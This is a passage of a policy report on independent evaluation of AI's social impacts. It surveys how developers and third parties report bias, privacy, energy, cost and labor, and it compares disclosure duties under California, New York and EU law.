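# Policy options for independent AI evaluation and for shared repositories of its results

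## What is an independent evaluation of AI's social impacts?

An independent evaluation of AI's social impacts tests or measures how an AI system affects people and society, without the system's developer controlling the methods, conclusions or publication. It can cover bias, leaks of private information, a model's energy use and the conditions of the workers who label its training data. There is no official standard for which impacts to measure or how. Solaiman, Talat and colleagues developed the main framework in workshops with experts from industry, universities, civil society and government, and published it in *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society* (2023). The paper defines social impact as a system's effect on people and society over any span of time, and focuses on harms that can already be measured.

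Most of these evaluations concern foundation models, which European Union law calls "general-purpose AI models." *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) points out that these models take large amounts of data and computing power to produce. Companies build many products on them, and people may use a foundation model inside an application without knowing it. A flaw in the model can pass into every product built on it, which is the main reason for testing the model itself.

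### Evaluations, benchmarks and audits

An evaluation is a systematic assessment of how a model behaves or what it costs. Much evaluation relies on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule, so that different models can be given the same test. An evaluation harness is the software that feeds a benchmark to a model and scores the answers. It typically puts each item into a prompt template, sends it to the model, stores the reply and compares it with an answer key. If an item has no single right answer, a second language model often grades the reply against a written rubric. Two widely available harnesses, Inspect from the United Kingdom and Moonshot from Singapore, come with many public benchmarks installed.

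Benchmark scores can be misleading. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026) tells evaluators to ask whether a benchmark measures the concept it is meant to measure (construct validity) and whether the result holds outside the test (external validity). A model trained on the test items may score higher than it would on new ones. The Network also warns that automatic grading encourages evaluators to test whatever a machine can score easily, and it advises them to check a sample of the grades against human judgment. The warning about automatic grading matters a great deal for social impacts because few of them can be graded against an answer key.

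Developers usually publish their own results in a system card, or model card, which describes a model's tests and limits at release. Customers and officials tend to rely on the card instead of running their own tests, according to *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), a survey of what developers and outsiders report.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient* (Casper et al., 2024) describes AI audits as structured evaluations of how well models and methods meet specific requirements. If a speech system makes errors on 12% of words in one accent and 19% in another, an evaluation can simply report those rates, while an audit compares the seven-point gap with a limit set beforehand to decide whether the system passes. People in the field don't always make this distinction. *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025) reports that "audit", "evaluation", "assessment" and "assurance"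 are used for nearly identical techniques, and advises readers to look at the purpose of a given exercise.

### Third-party does not mean independent

An evaluation is first-party if the model's developer conducts it and third-party if anyone else does. Suppose a company wants to know whether its chatbot gives worse answers to people who write in dialect. Its own staff can run the test, or it can hire a consultancy under a contract that lets the company choose the questions and approve the text before publication. A university laboratory could also buy an ordinary subscription, run the test and publish the results without anyone's approval. The consultancy and the laboratory are both third parties, but only the laboratory is independent.

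Bommasani and colleagues avoid the confusion by calling hired contractors "second parties", but others have not adopted the term. The Federation of American Scientists, in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), counts vendors that a company selects as third parties, and complains that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on those vendors and on companies' own tests. "Entirely" is too strong for social impacts, because academics publish many tests that no company asked for.

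Independence also comes in degrees. Bogen judges it by asking who decides which systems the evaluator examines, what questions the evaluator may ask, and how much of the findings the public sees. She still sees value in less independent evaluations, because a company's own staff have access that no outsider has and their records can help a later inspector.

The issue became more pressing in the autumn of 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with third-party evaluators amid doubts about the evaluators' independence and the state of their science (Huo, 2026, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*). More than a hundred researchers, practitioners and leaders of organizations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about outside evaluators who work inside AI companies. The signatories want evaluators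 to keep full editorial control, and they want no developer to own or govern an evaluator or do other significant business with it. They also want no payment to depend on what the evaluator finds, though their conditions leave room for a fixed fee.

### Seven things to measure

Solaiman and colleagues list seven dimensions that an evaluator can examine in a model before it is put to a particular use: bias and representational harm, sensitive content, unequal performance, privacy, environmental impact, financial cost, and the labor behind data and content moderation. Other lists exist, and none is generally accepted. Reuel and colleagues chose the Solaiman list for their survey because the alternatives were too detailed to apply, too coarse, or limited to a model's outputs.

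An outsider with an ordinary account can measure the first four at least in part. To measure bias, for example, the evaluator can give a model thousands of prompts that differ only in the social group they name, then count how often each occupation, adjective or sentiment appears with each group. The counts need interpretation, because a stereotype detector may flag a fact, such as a high rate of lactose intolerance in some population, and because the categories vary between countries.

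Sensitive content covers hate speech, threats, and violent or sexual material. Evaluators usually run a model's replies through a classifier such as Google's Perspective API, which scores each text for toxicity, and report how many replies exceed a threshold. Solaiman and colleagues note that such tools too often flag harmless mentions of identity groups and miss coded insults. Results may also differ between studies that use different versions of the classifier.

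Unequal performance means that a model works better for some groups of people than for others. It differs from bias, which concerns what the model associates with those groups. To measure unequal performance, the evaluator scores the same task separately for each group and compares the results. If a model answers 90% of questions correctly in English and 60% in Swahili, the ratio of worst to best is 0.67, a gap that a single average would not show. These comparisons become harder when groups are defined by several characteristics at once. Ten yes-or-no characteristics define 1,024 combinations, and most of them will have too little data for a reliable result.

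A standard privacy test checks for memorization. The evaluator gives the model the opening of a document from its training data and sees whether the model continues it word for word, perhaps revealing someone's phone number or address. This works best when the evaluator has the training data. An outsider without it can still try to extract personal details by prompting, but will have trouble proving that a plausible-looking address is real.

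The other three dimensions depend much more on the company's own records. For environmental cost, tools such as CodeCarbon estimate how much electricity a computation uses, then multiply it by the carbon emissions per unit of electricity on the local grid. A training run that uses 1,000 megawatt-hours causes about 400 tonnes of carbon dioxide on a grid that emits 400 grams per kilowatt-hour, and 50 tonnes on one that emits 50 grams. So the evaluator needs to know how much electricity the run used and where the data center is. Anyone can measure the electricity used by a model they run on their own machines, but not by one that runs only on the developer's. Researchers also disagree about whether the total should include emissions from making the chips.

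Financial cost counts as a social impact because it determines who can afford to build and use AI systems. A common way to estimate it is to multiply the number of chips by the hours they ran and the rental price per hour. Running a thousand chips for 30 days at two dollars an hour each costs $1.44 million, not including staff, data or failed attempts. Outsiders can observe some of the costs. Many services charge by the token, a fragment of a word, and languages that were rare in training can break into more tokens, so their speakers pay more for the same request.

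The last dimension concerns the people who label training data and review disturbing material. An evaluator checks their working conditions against a published standard, such as the Fairwork principles from the Oxford Internet Institute, and looks at factors such as pay, breaks, psychological support and the amount of traumatic content in one session. Prompting the model will not reveal these conditions. Developers often contract the work out to other firms, which makes the reporting harder to follow, and workers in insecure jobs have reason not to complain.

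### A base model and its effects in use

All seven dimensions belong to the base system, meaning a model and its components with no fixed application. Solaiman and colleagues treat effects on people and society separately, under five headings: trust and autonomy; inequality, marginalization and violence; concentration of authority; labor and creativity; and the wider ecosystem and environment. At the base level, "labor" refers to the workers who helped make the model, while at the level of society it refers to people whose jobs the model may change.

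To test a base model for bias, a researcher can run a benchmark in an afternoon. To find out whether a hiring product built on that model keeps qualified people out of work, the researcher needs to know which employers use it, whom they rejected and what would have happened without it. That requires sampling, consent, sensitive personal data and time. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger et al., 2023) gives further examples of effects that only studies of this second kind can show, including changes in the labor market, in political polarization, and in water supplies that a nearby data center uses for cooling.

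Neither kind of evaluation replaces the other. A skewed association in a model's output is a warning, but how much damage it does may depend on the product. Solaiman and colleagues concede that tests without a context give only narrow insight, but defend them as a way to catch patterns that would be unacceptable anywhere. Policy proposals tend to concentrate on the base level because the developer controls matters at that level and can report on them before release.

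### Who the evaluators are, and why anyone wants them

Academics choose their own questions and publish the answers. Nonprofits range from civil rights groups to technical organizations such as METR, which tests advanced models with the cooperation of their developers. Commercial auditors sell assessments, often to the companies they assess. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (Center for Democracy and Technology, 2026) describes some current proposals to turn private assessors into "independent verification organizations" that certify models against set requirements.

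Governments have their own institutes. The International Network that published the guide to automated testing includes nine countries and the European Union. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology launched a program in July 2026 that grades models in selected areas on private test data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Keeping the data private makes it less likely that a model has already trained on the answers. Much of this official work measures capability. The Network's guide deals largely with what models can do and leaves out tests of how they tend to behave, which would include most measurements of bias and toxicity.

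The California report, which Governor Gavin Newsom requested in September 2024 and which appeared in June 2025, contains the fullest official argument for using outside evaluators. Bommasani and colleagues argue that developers alone cannot understand a technology that spreads this fast. Thousands of outsiders are willing to test models, far more than any company employs or hires. These outsiders also differ from developers in background, discipline and location, so they may notice harms that developers overlook, especially harms to people unlike the developers themselves. Their findings are easier to trust because they have no commercial or contractual tie to the company. To support the case for independence, the report draws a reasonable analogy with the energy industry, where companies did not fully share what they knew about climate change with the public. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads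 the evaluation group Humane Intelligence, made a similar complaint about AI companies in a keynote recorded in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, saying that they "write their own tests and they grade themselves".

The argument for having many, diverse testers is strongest where a tester needs only a user account and a good question, as with bias or sensitive content. More testers would not reveal a closed data center's electricity bill. The report by Bommasani and colleagues also excludes AI's effects on jobs and data centers' effects on the environment, so applying its argument to those impacts goes beyond what it covers.

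Developers also see a use for outside assessors, but a narrower one. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, wrote in 2025 that third-party assessments can, where appropriate, confirm a company's safety claims, add independent methods and supply missing expertise. An assessor who only confirms claims will seldom find a harm that the company never thought to make a claim about. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* says that outside review can reduce conflicts of interest and bring in more perspectives, but that it remains very hard to build a test that reliably measures what the assessor wants to measure.

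Reuel and colleagues call for three groups of policies. Disclosure mandates would require developers to publish or report information only they have, such as energy use and labor conditions. Support for independent evaluators would give outsiders the money, access and legal protection to run their own tests. Shared repositories would collect third-party results in a common format so people could find and compare them.

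## Who evaluates these impacts today, and what goes unmeasured?

Outside researchers publish most of the detailed evaluations of what AI models produce, such as stereotyped or toxic text. Evaluations of energy use, cost and labor depend much more on developers' own records, and developers publish little from them. The main evidence for this split is a survey by Reuel and colleagues of 186 reports that developers issued with new models and 248 sources that appeared after release.

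Researchers at Google DeepMind had already found related gaps when they reviewed more than 200 safety evaluations in *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024). Few evaluations covered anything but text, and several known risks had no evaluation at all. Most examined the model by itself and ignored the setting in which people use it. The review cataloged the available tests, while Reuel and colleagues looked at who had published results for which models, and in how much detail.

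### How the survey worked

Reuel and colleagues ran their searches from July to October 2025, so they cover no models released later. They collected technical reports, system cards, blog posts and press releases from 54 developers, and treated everything from a model's launch as one report. To find outside evaluations, they used a literature search tool with terms such as "stereotype", "carbon" and "moderation", and kept only peer-reviewed papers. They also added public leaderboards, which rank models by score.

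Of the 248 later sources, 211 contain only third-party results, 17 contain only developers' results on their own models, and 20 contain a developer's results on both its own and competitors' models. Reuel and colleagues count the results on competitors' models as third-party, which fits the definition, though a developer testing its competitors is hardly disinterested. They left out joint work between developers and evaluators such as METR and the UK AI Security Institute because it dealt with subjects like biosecurity. Developers' own documents report mostly internal evaluations anyway. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* maps 519 evaluations from 75 system cards and classes 68% as internal.

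The survey's scores run from 0 to 3 and measure how detailed the reporting is. For example, a report with nothing specific about bias gets 0, and a bare statement that the company checks for bias gets 1. A result on a named benchmark earns 2, or 3 if the developer also explains the method well enough for a reader to understand or repeat the test. For environmental impact and financial cost, technical details that a reader could use to estimate them, such as chip type and running time, earn 1. An actual figure earns 2, or 3 if the developer explains where it came from.

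### What developers report

Developers' results on their own models average 0.77 on this scale, and third-party results average 2.64. The developers' average includes results they published some time after launch. Release reports alone average about 0.55.

The next table breaks the release reports down by dimension. The averages are approximate because they come from the paper's rounded quarterly scores. The last column counts third-party results, and a paper that tests several models counts once for each model.

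| Dimension | Release reports scoring above 0 (of 186) | Average, all release reports | Average, reports above 0 | Third-party results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive content | 93 (50%) | 0.9 | 1.8 | 1,388 |
| Financial cost | 86 (46%) | 0.5 | 1.2 | 164 |
| Environmental impact | 77 (41%) | 0.6 | 1.6 | 154 |
| Unequal performance | 65 (35%) | 0.7 | 2.0 | 386 |
| Bias | 61 (33%) | 0.7 | 2.1 | 465 |
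| Privacy | 32 (17%) | 0.3 | 1.6 | 162 |
| Labor | 15 (8%) | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0 |

Labor is the least covered category. Only 8% of release reports contain anything specific about the people who label data or review content (the figure was 12% in the paper's first version, from November 2025), and the survey found no third-party results on the subject. Developers and third parties both give sensitive content the most attention. One academic told the interviewers that companies focus on toxicity because it fits their existing idea of a reputational risk, whereas bias and unequal performance are less obvious to them.

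Companies differ a great deal. These are the average scores of some well-known developers' release reports:

| Developer (releases) | Sensitive content | Financial cost | Environment | Unequal performance | Bias | Privacy | Labor | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta (8) | 1.75 | 1.00 | 2.75 | 0.75 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.18 |
| Google (15) | 1.80 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.20 | 1.80 | 1.13 | 0.60 | 1.17 |
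| Cohere (6) | 1.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 2.00 | 1.83 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek (5) | 1.20 | 1.40 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.77 |
| OpenAI (17) | 1.29 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 1.18 | 1.47 | 0.47 | 0.24 | 0.74 |
| Anthropic (9) | 1.33 | 0.22 | 0 | 0.67 | 1.22 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.51 |
| Mistral (11) | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0 | 1.36 | 0.27 | 0 | 0 | 0.32 |
| xAI (3) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ten of the 54 developers, including xAI, scored zero on everything. Even the leaders average little more than 1, the score for a vague mention. The overall column also doesn't show which subjects a company reports well. Meta leads because of its environmental reporting, a subject on which Anthropic's release reports contained nothing. Because each average covers several years of releases, it can overstate the current reporting of a company that used to report more.

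### How reporting has changed

Environmental reporting has fallen the most. The average release scored about 1.6 on environmental impact in 2022, about 0.6 in 2023 and 2024, and 0.2 in the first three quarters of 2025. Bias reporting fell less, from about 0.9 in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and 2025.

New entrants could explain part of this, since the sample grows from 17 releases in 2022 to 74 in 2024, and developers that never reported much would pull the average down. Reuel and colleagues therefore compared successive models from the same company. Meta scored 3 on bias for its OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2 models, but 0 or 1 for the four later Llama releases in the comparison. The researchers found similar declines at Google and Anthropic.

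The environmental trend is less uniform than the averages suggest. Meta kept scoring 3 for nearly every model, including Llama 4 in April 2025. Google provided no environmental information with any of the four Gemini releases but included some in its reports for Gemma 1, 2 and 3, whose weights anyone can download.

Reporting partly recovered in the third quarter of 2025, when the overall average rose from 0.28 to 0.66. The bias score rose from 0.32 to 1.09 and privacy from 0 to 0.64, while environmental impact fell further, from 0.27 to 0.18, and labor stayed at zero. The quarter had only 11 releases, so these changes are weak evidence of a trend. Four fully detailed reports would be enough to produce the whole bias score.

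Some information is published long after a model's release. OpenAI's fairness results for GPT-3.5 appeared a year and a half after the model did, and environmental figures for Gemini 2.0 and Mistral Large took roughly six to eighteen months. These later reports tend to be more thorough, but many customers will have chosen a model by then.

### Do outsiders really report that much better?

The gap between 0.77 and 2.64 exaggerates the difference between developers and outsiders. Every release report was scored on all seven dimensions, with a zero for each one it did not mention, and 873 of the resulting 1,302 scores are zeros. Outside papers were included only if they evaluated something, and they get no zeros for the dimensions they leave out. If a university laboratory tests a model thoroughly for bias and nothing else, it scores 3. A developer that publishes the same test at release gets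 one 3 and six zeros, an average of 0.43.

Without the zeros, the release reports average about 1.7, which cuts the gap with the third-party average roughly in half, to almost a full point. For financial cost, the gap seems to disappear. The paper's figures imply that third-party results on cost average only about 1, much the same as the release reports that contain anything on the subject.

The zeros still matter to anyone who relies on release reports. A customer who wants to know how much energy a model uses can't find out from a report that omits it, even if the report covers toxicity well. The developers' low average is therefore a reasonable measure of how much they disclose, but a poor basis for judging which group evaluates more carefully.

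The scale also favors academic papers. Peer reviewers expect authors to describe their data and methods, which a score of 3 requires, while a system card often summarizes many tests in a few pages. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that they did not judge whether the methods were sound. A fully documented bias test could score 3 even if it ignored nonbinary people. The scores show only that third-party coverage is more detailed, although the paper's abstract calls it "more rigorous".

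Reuel and colleagues also ran a regression to estimate how much lower the odds of a high score are when developers report on their own models. It controls for the year, the type of organization, the developer and its country, and whether the model's weights are open. In one version, the coefficient runs from −2.2 for financial cost to −4.8 for privacy. A coefficient of −2.2 divides the odds by about nine, so if a third-party result had a 90% chance of reaching some score, a comparable first-party result would have a chance of about 50%. At −4.8, the chance would be about 7%. The data can't establish a gap for labor because there are no third-party results to compare with. The regression makes some other explanations less likely, such as differences between countries, but it uses the same zeros as the simple averages and so has the same problem.

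Differences between scorers probably matter less. Some items had two scorers, who didn't always agree, but first-party results still came out lower after the researchers adjusted for how strict each scorer was.

The survey also has a possible conflict of interest, which the paper discloses. It is a project of EvalEval, a research coalition hosted by Hugging Face, the University of Edinburgh and EleutherAI. Hugging Face and EleutherAI also release models, so the survey includes them as developers. Their average scores, 0.43 and 0.61, are unremarkable and show no obvious sign of favoritism. A coalition that studies evaluation has an interest in finding that more evaluation is needed, but it has published its scores, so anyone can check them.

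### Which models and impacts outsiders choose

Outside researchers tend to test models that are already well known. GPT-4, Llama 2 and Llama 3 attracted the most third-party evaluations, followed by several versions of Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Reuel and colleagues attribute this mainly to the models' popularity, though they note that usage figures for closed models are hard to get.

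Testing popular models first makes sense because their flaws affect more people, but it disadvantages users of less common models. Reuel and colleagues found that models for languages with little training data receive far less scrutiny of their social impacts. Their search favored prominent models, which may exaggerate the pattern, but they believe it would remain without that bias. One interviewee added that some regions have fewer resources for evaluation. Speakers of a small language may have only one good model, so they can't simply switch to one that outsiders have tested more.

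Independent evaluations also lag behind model releases. GPT-4 and Llama 2 came out in 2023, yet they were still among the most evaluated models in a search that ended in late 2025. The search covered only peer-reviewed papers, which probably explains some of the lag, since review takes months. Even so, a customer choosing a new model will often find that the best independent evidence is about an older one.

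Third-party evaluators also cover some impacts far more than others. Sensitive content accounts for 51% of all third-party results in the survey, and environmental impact, privacy and financial cost for about 6% each. The 51% may overstate how much separate work has been done on toxicity, because each source contributes about 12 results on average and a single leaderboard can cover dozens of models. But the order is roughly what one would expect, since an ordinary account is enough to test a closed model for toxicity but not to measure its energy use.

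The survey also covers only the base model and deliberately does not assess whether an AI product causes people to lose their jobs or changes whom they trust. Its scores therefore don't reflect the gap that Rauh and colleagues found between tests of models and studies of their use, and better system cards would not close that gap.

### Missing methods and deliberate omissions

A zero can mean that nobody knows how to measure an impact, that the company never tried, or that it has a result and chose not to publish it, and the scores don't show which. To look for explanations, Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people in September and October 2025: five from companies, two from nonprofits, two academics and one from a civil society group. They recruited participants through their own contacts and referrals from those contacts, and seven of the ten were in the United States. Their interview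 guide instructed interviewers to show participants charts of the reporting trends before asking what caused them. The answers can therefore suggest reasons for a decline, but they are not independent evidence that it happened.

The case that developers deliberately omit information is strongest for environmental impact. Developers have published these figures before, so they know how to produce them. An interviewee who develops evaluations at a company said that the environment "has become a touchy subject" and that companies report nothing because they don't want to look bad. Developers probably omit financial costs deliberately too. A company may not know the exact cost of one model, since staff time and failed experiments are hard to assign to a single model, but it should know how many chips it used and for how long.

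Both methodological problems and company priorities limit the evaluation of bias. An academic pointed out that some stereotypes depend so heavily on context that no evaluation exists for them. But a model designer at a company said that bias was not a priority and that, given the political climate, "it's something we downplay." Existing bias tests are imperfect, but so were the tests companies had when they reported more.

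Reuel and colleagues attribute the gaps in privacy and labor to a lack of reliable methods. This is only partly convincing for privacy, because outsiders produced 162 privacy results and Google scored 3 on privacy for PaLM 2, Gemma 2 and Gemini 2.5. It is less convincing for labor. The psychological harm of reviewing violent material is hard to measure, especially when a contractor in another country employs the workers, but a company can publish how many people labeled its data, where they live and what they earned without any new methods. Google's labor score fell from 3 for PaLM 2 in May 2023 to 2 for Gemini 1.0, 1 for Gemini 1.5 and 0 for Gemini 2.0 and 2.5.

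A legal duty to disclose could reveal energy and labor records that companies already hold, but better tests of context-dependent bias need research funding first. The model designer who spoke about downplaying bias said companies often run evaluations only if the evaluations help sell the product or affect business metrics, "or if regulation forces us."

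## What could the law make developers disclose?

Laws that require disclosure are most useful for facts that nobody outside the company can establish. Reuel and colleagues name four: the sources of the training data, the infrastructure used for training, the labor behind the model, and what the model cost to build. By late 2026, California and the European Union had laws that cover parts of the first two. California, the European Union and New York do not require companies to publish what they pay data labelers or what a model cost to build.

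### What a useful disclosure would contain

In a useful disclosure of training data, the company would name the largest datasets and websites, say when it collected them, and give the share of text in each language. It would also say whether the data contain personal information and whether it trained the model on its users' conversations. A statement that the model learned from "publicly available web data" helps almost nobody. A privacy researcher who knows the names of the datasets can test whether the model memorized passages from them. If Swahili makes up 0.1% of the text, an evaluator has a good reason to test the model in Swahili.

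The basic energy figure is the electricity used in training, but a reader also needs to know what that figure covers. A data center draws more power than its computers use, because it also runs cooling and loses some power in delivery. If the computers use 1,000 megawatt-hours and the overhead multiplies that by 1.2, the total is 1,200 megawatt-hours. The training run would then cause 480 tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions on a grid that emits 0.4 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, but 60 tonnes on one that emits 0.05 kilograms.

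The disclosure must therefore include the location, or at least the electricity grid. The developer should also state whether the total includes failed runs and early experiments, and whether it has subtracted renewable electricity bought elsewhere. Water use and the emissions from making the chips need their own entries.

The type of chip and its running time would let a reader check the energy figure. If a company reports 60,000 chip-days on chips that draw 700 watts each, the chips alone used about 1,008 megawatt-hours, so a claim of 300 would need explaining. The reader could also estimate the cost of the computing, which would be $2.88 million at two dollars per chip-hour. A full cost disclosure would add staff, data and abandoned experiments.

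The law could require developers to disclose how many people labeled data or reviewed content, in which countries, and for which contractors. Developers would also report limits on workers' exposure to disturbing material, the psychological support offered, and both the lowest and the median hourly pay, since an average can hide the worst-paid group. The contractors' names may matter most, because without them a labor inspector or journalist can't easily find the workers and check the other disclosures.

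### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers "frontier" models, which the National Law Review describes as foundation models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a developer must publish a transparency report when it releases such a model or substantially modifies one. The report must include the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, and the model's release date, supported languages, output types, intended uses and any general restrictions on use.

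Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Their reports must summarize their assessments of those risks, the results, and how far third-party evaluators were involved. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* lets the state's attorney general seek up to $1 million per violation if these developers fail to publish a required document, but it sets no penalty for smaller developers.

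A company could meet every public duty in SB 53 and still score zero on all seven dimensions in the survey by Reuel and colleagues. The list of languages is the only required item close to any of those dimensions, and a developer can list Swahili without saying how much worse the model performs in it. The law is also narrower than the report that inspired it, in which Bommasani and colleagues listed data acquisition, safety practices, testing before release, and downstream impacts among the areas where policy could improve transparency. SB 53 covers only safety practices and testing.

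The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires almost the same transparency report starting January 1, 2027. The governor signed the original bill in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment added California's revenue threshold. It also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

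Little of this concerns social impacts, as New York's definition of catastrophic risk shows. The definition covers only risks of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than fifty people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must also come from a single incident in which a model helps make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. This excludes a hiring model that wrongly rejects thousands of applicants, as well as a data center's emissions.

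Unlike California, New York will have a new office, within its Department of Financial Services, to administer the RAISE Act. The office may consider additional reporting or publication requirements that promote safety and transparency. But such rules have to fit the purpose of the act, and the legislature's findings are about catastrophic risk, so a rule on data labelers' pay would be an obvious target for a lawsuit.

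Still, a legislature could reuse the three duties that the two laws place on large developers, which are to summarize their assessments, report the results and say how far outsiders took part. If the same duties applied to tests for bias or privacy leaks, and a company that had run none had to say so, readers could tell whether it had not tested a model or had not published the results, which they can't tell from the survey's zeros.

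### California's training-data law

AB 2013, a separate California law, has required developers to publish documentation of their training data since January 1, 2026. It has no size threshold. The law firm Goodwin (2025) notes that it applies to individuals, corporations and government agencies that make or substantially modify a generative AI system for public use by Californians. It covers systems released since the start of 2022. The only exemptions are for systems used solely for security and integrity, systems used solely to operate aircraft, and defense systems available only to federal bodies.

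California's *Civil Code section 3111* lists twelve items for a "high-level summary" of the datasets. They include the sources or owners, the number of data points, the collection dates, and whether the developer bought or licensed the data. The developer must also say whether the data include personal information, copyrighted material or synthetic data, and describe any cleaning of the data.

For privacy, this gives an evaluator only a starting point. "Yes, the data include personal information" could describe a few public biographies or millions of private messages. Developers can give the number of data points as a general range, and they don't have to disclose the mix of languages. The law requires developers of labeled datasets to describe the types of labels, but not who applied them or under what working terms.

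### The EU's duties for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act requires the most disclosure, though only part of it is public. Every provider of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of the content used to train it. Most providers must also keep technical documentation for the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises these models, and give some information to companies that build products on the model. The Act exempts free and open-source models from these last two duties unless they pose "systemic risk", a category for the most advanced models.

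Annex XI of the European Union's AI Act lists what providers must include in a model's technical documentation, including the computing resources used in training, methods for detecting biases in the data, and the model's "known or estimated energy consumption". The transparency chapter of the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has a form for recording this information. Providers that don't sign the code must meet the same legal duties in some other way.

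The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* has a box for training energy in megawatt-hours, to at least two significant figures, and another for the method of measurement. It also has boxes for chip-days and total computation, so an official could run the kind of check described above. But it has no box for the data center's location, carbon emissions or water use. From the example's 1,000 megawatt-hours alone, officials could not tell whether the run caused 480 tonnes of emissions or 60. They also might not know whether the figure included the overhead, unless the company explained this in the method box. A provider may also enter "N/A" if its cloud or hardware supplier withholds the information needed for an estimate, but must then say what is missing.

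For a model's use after training, the form covers only how much computation a benchmark task takes, not the total electricity that users' requests consume. The item most closely related to labor is a description of how the provider obtained its data, including "methods and resources used to annotate data", which a company could complete without mentioning pay.

The EU's public summary of training content is more concrete than California's. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires providers to name large public datasets, list the top 10% of scraped internet domains by amount of content, and say whether they used data from their own users. To protect trade secrets, it lets them describe licensed data only briefly, give the total size of each type of data in one of three very broad ranges, and withhold the exact mix.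 The Commission suggests that product makers can use the summary to judge the diversity of the data, but that will be hard without proportions. For example, a summary can list a Swahili news site that supplied almost none of the text.

These duties have applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and models already on the market have until August 2, 2027. Enforcement began on August 2, 2026. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The AI Omnibus, an amending package, has delayed rules for certain high-risk systems until December 2027 or later, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), but enforcement of the general-purpose rules went ahead.

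*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026. Until then providers had little to fear, and *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five published training-content summaries by January 12, none from a major provider.

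### What the laws leave out

The table compares the required contents with the seven dimensions. "Officials" means regulators can request the information but the public has no right to see it.

| Dimension | SB 53 and RAISE Act | AB 2013 (public) | EU duties for general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | Nothing | Data sources and cleaning | Methods for addressing bias in the data (officials) |
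| Sensitive content | Nothing | Data cleaning | Removal of illegal content from the data (public, in part) |
| Unequal performance | Supported languages | Nothing | Languages and regions in the data (officials) |
| Privacy | Nothing | Whether the data include personal information | Scraped domains and use of user data (public) |
| Environmental impact | Nothing | Nothing | Training energy (officials) |
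| Financial cost | Nothing | Whether the developer bought or licensed data | Chip-days, but no prices (officials) |
| Labor | Nothing | Types of labels | Annotation methods and resources (officials) |

No cell in the table contains a test result. The laws cover what data went into a model, and sometimes how the developer cleaned it, but not whether the finished model stereotypes people or repeats their addresses. The EU's extra duties for models with systemic risk are a partial exception. Providers of these models must address threats to fundamental rights, so the files they keep for the AI Office could include information about discrimination.

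The EU may fill the environmental gap first. In 2026 the Commission consulted companies on how to measure AI's energy use and emissions, and it is considering a public label, according to Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement*. The Commission said a full picture would require data on computing resources, electricity, hardware and location. Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, points out in *Energy and resource efficiency* that AI also consumes growing amounts of water and raw materials, which the EU's form does not cover.

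### Public or regulator-only?

Companies have a reasonable argument for keeping some figures confidential, because a competitor who knows how much electricity a training run used, and on which chips, can estimate how much computation went into the model. Publishing energy use as a range would reveal less. The EU's form already treats model size this way. The AI Office can request the number of parameters to two significant figures, while companies that build on the model get only a range, such as 50 to 100 billion. For location, readers only need to know which electricity grid supplied the building, so companies could withhold its address.

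The argument is much weaker for labor. The wages a contractor pays image labelers reveal little about how the model works, even if the company would rather not publish them.

Confidential reporting also depends on the regulator requesting the information. Under the EU code, the AI Office may request only the items that are strictly necessary for its tasks at the time, so a company could keep an energy figure on file for years without anyone reading it. The code only encourages companies to consider publishing. A hospital that wants to choose whichever of two models uses less energy can't compare unpublished figures. Public reports also let outsiders spot omissions, which allowed Reuel and colleagues to show that Meta's reporting on bias had declined.

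California uses both approaches. Large developers send the state's emergency services office summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, and the office accepts them confidentially, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. In public documents, a developer may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but it must keep the full text for five years and, as far as those concerns allow, describe what it removed and why. For energy and labor, this redaction rule seems better than secrecy by default because readers at least learn that a figure exists.

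### Free text or a template?

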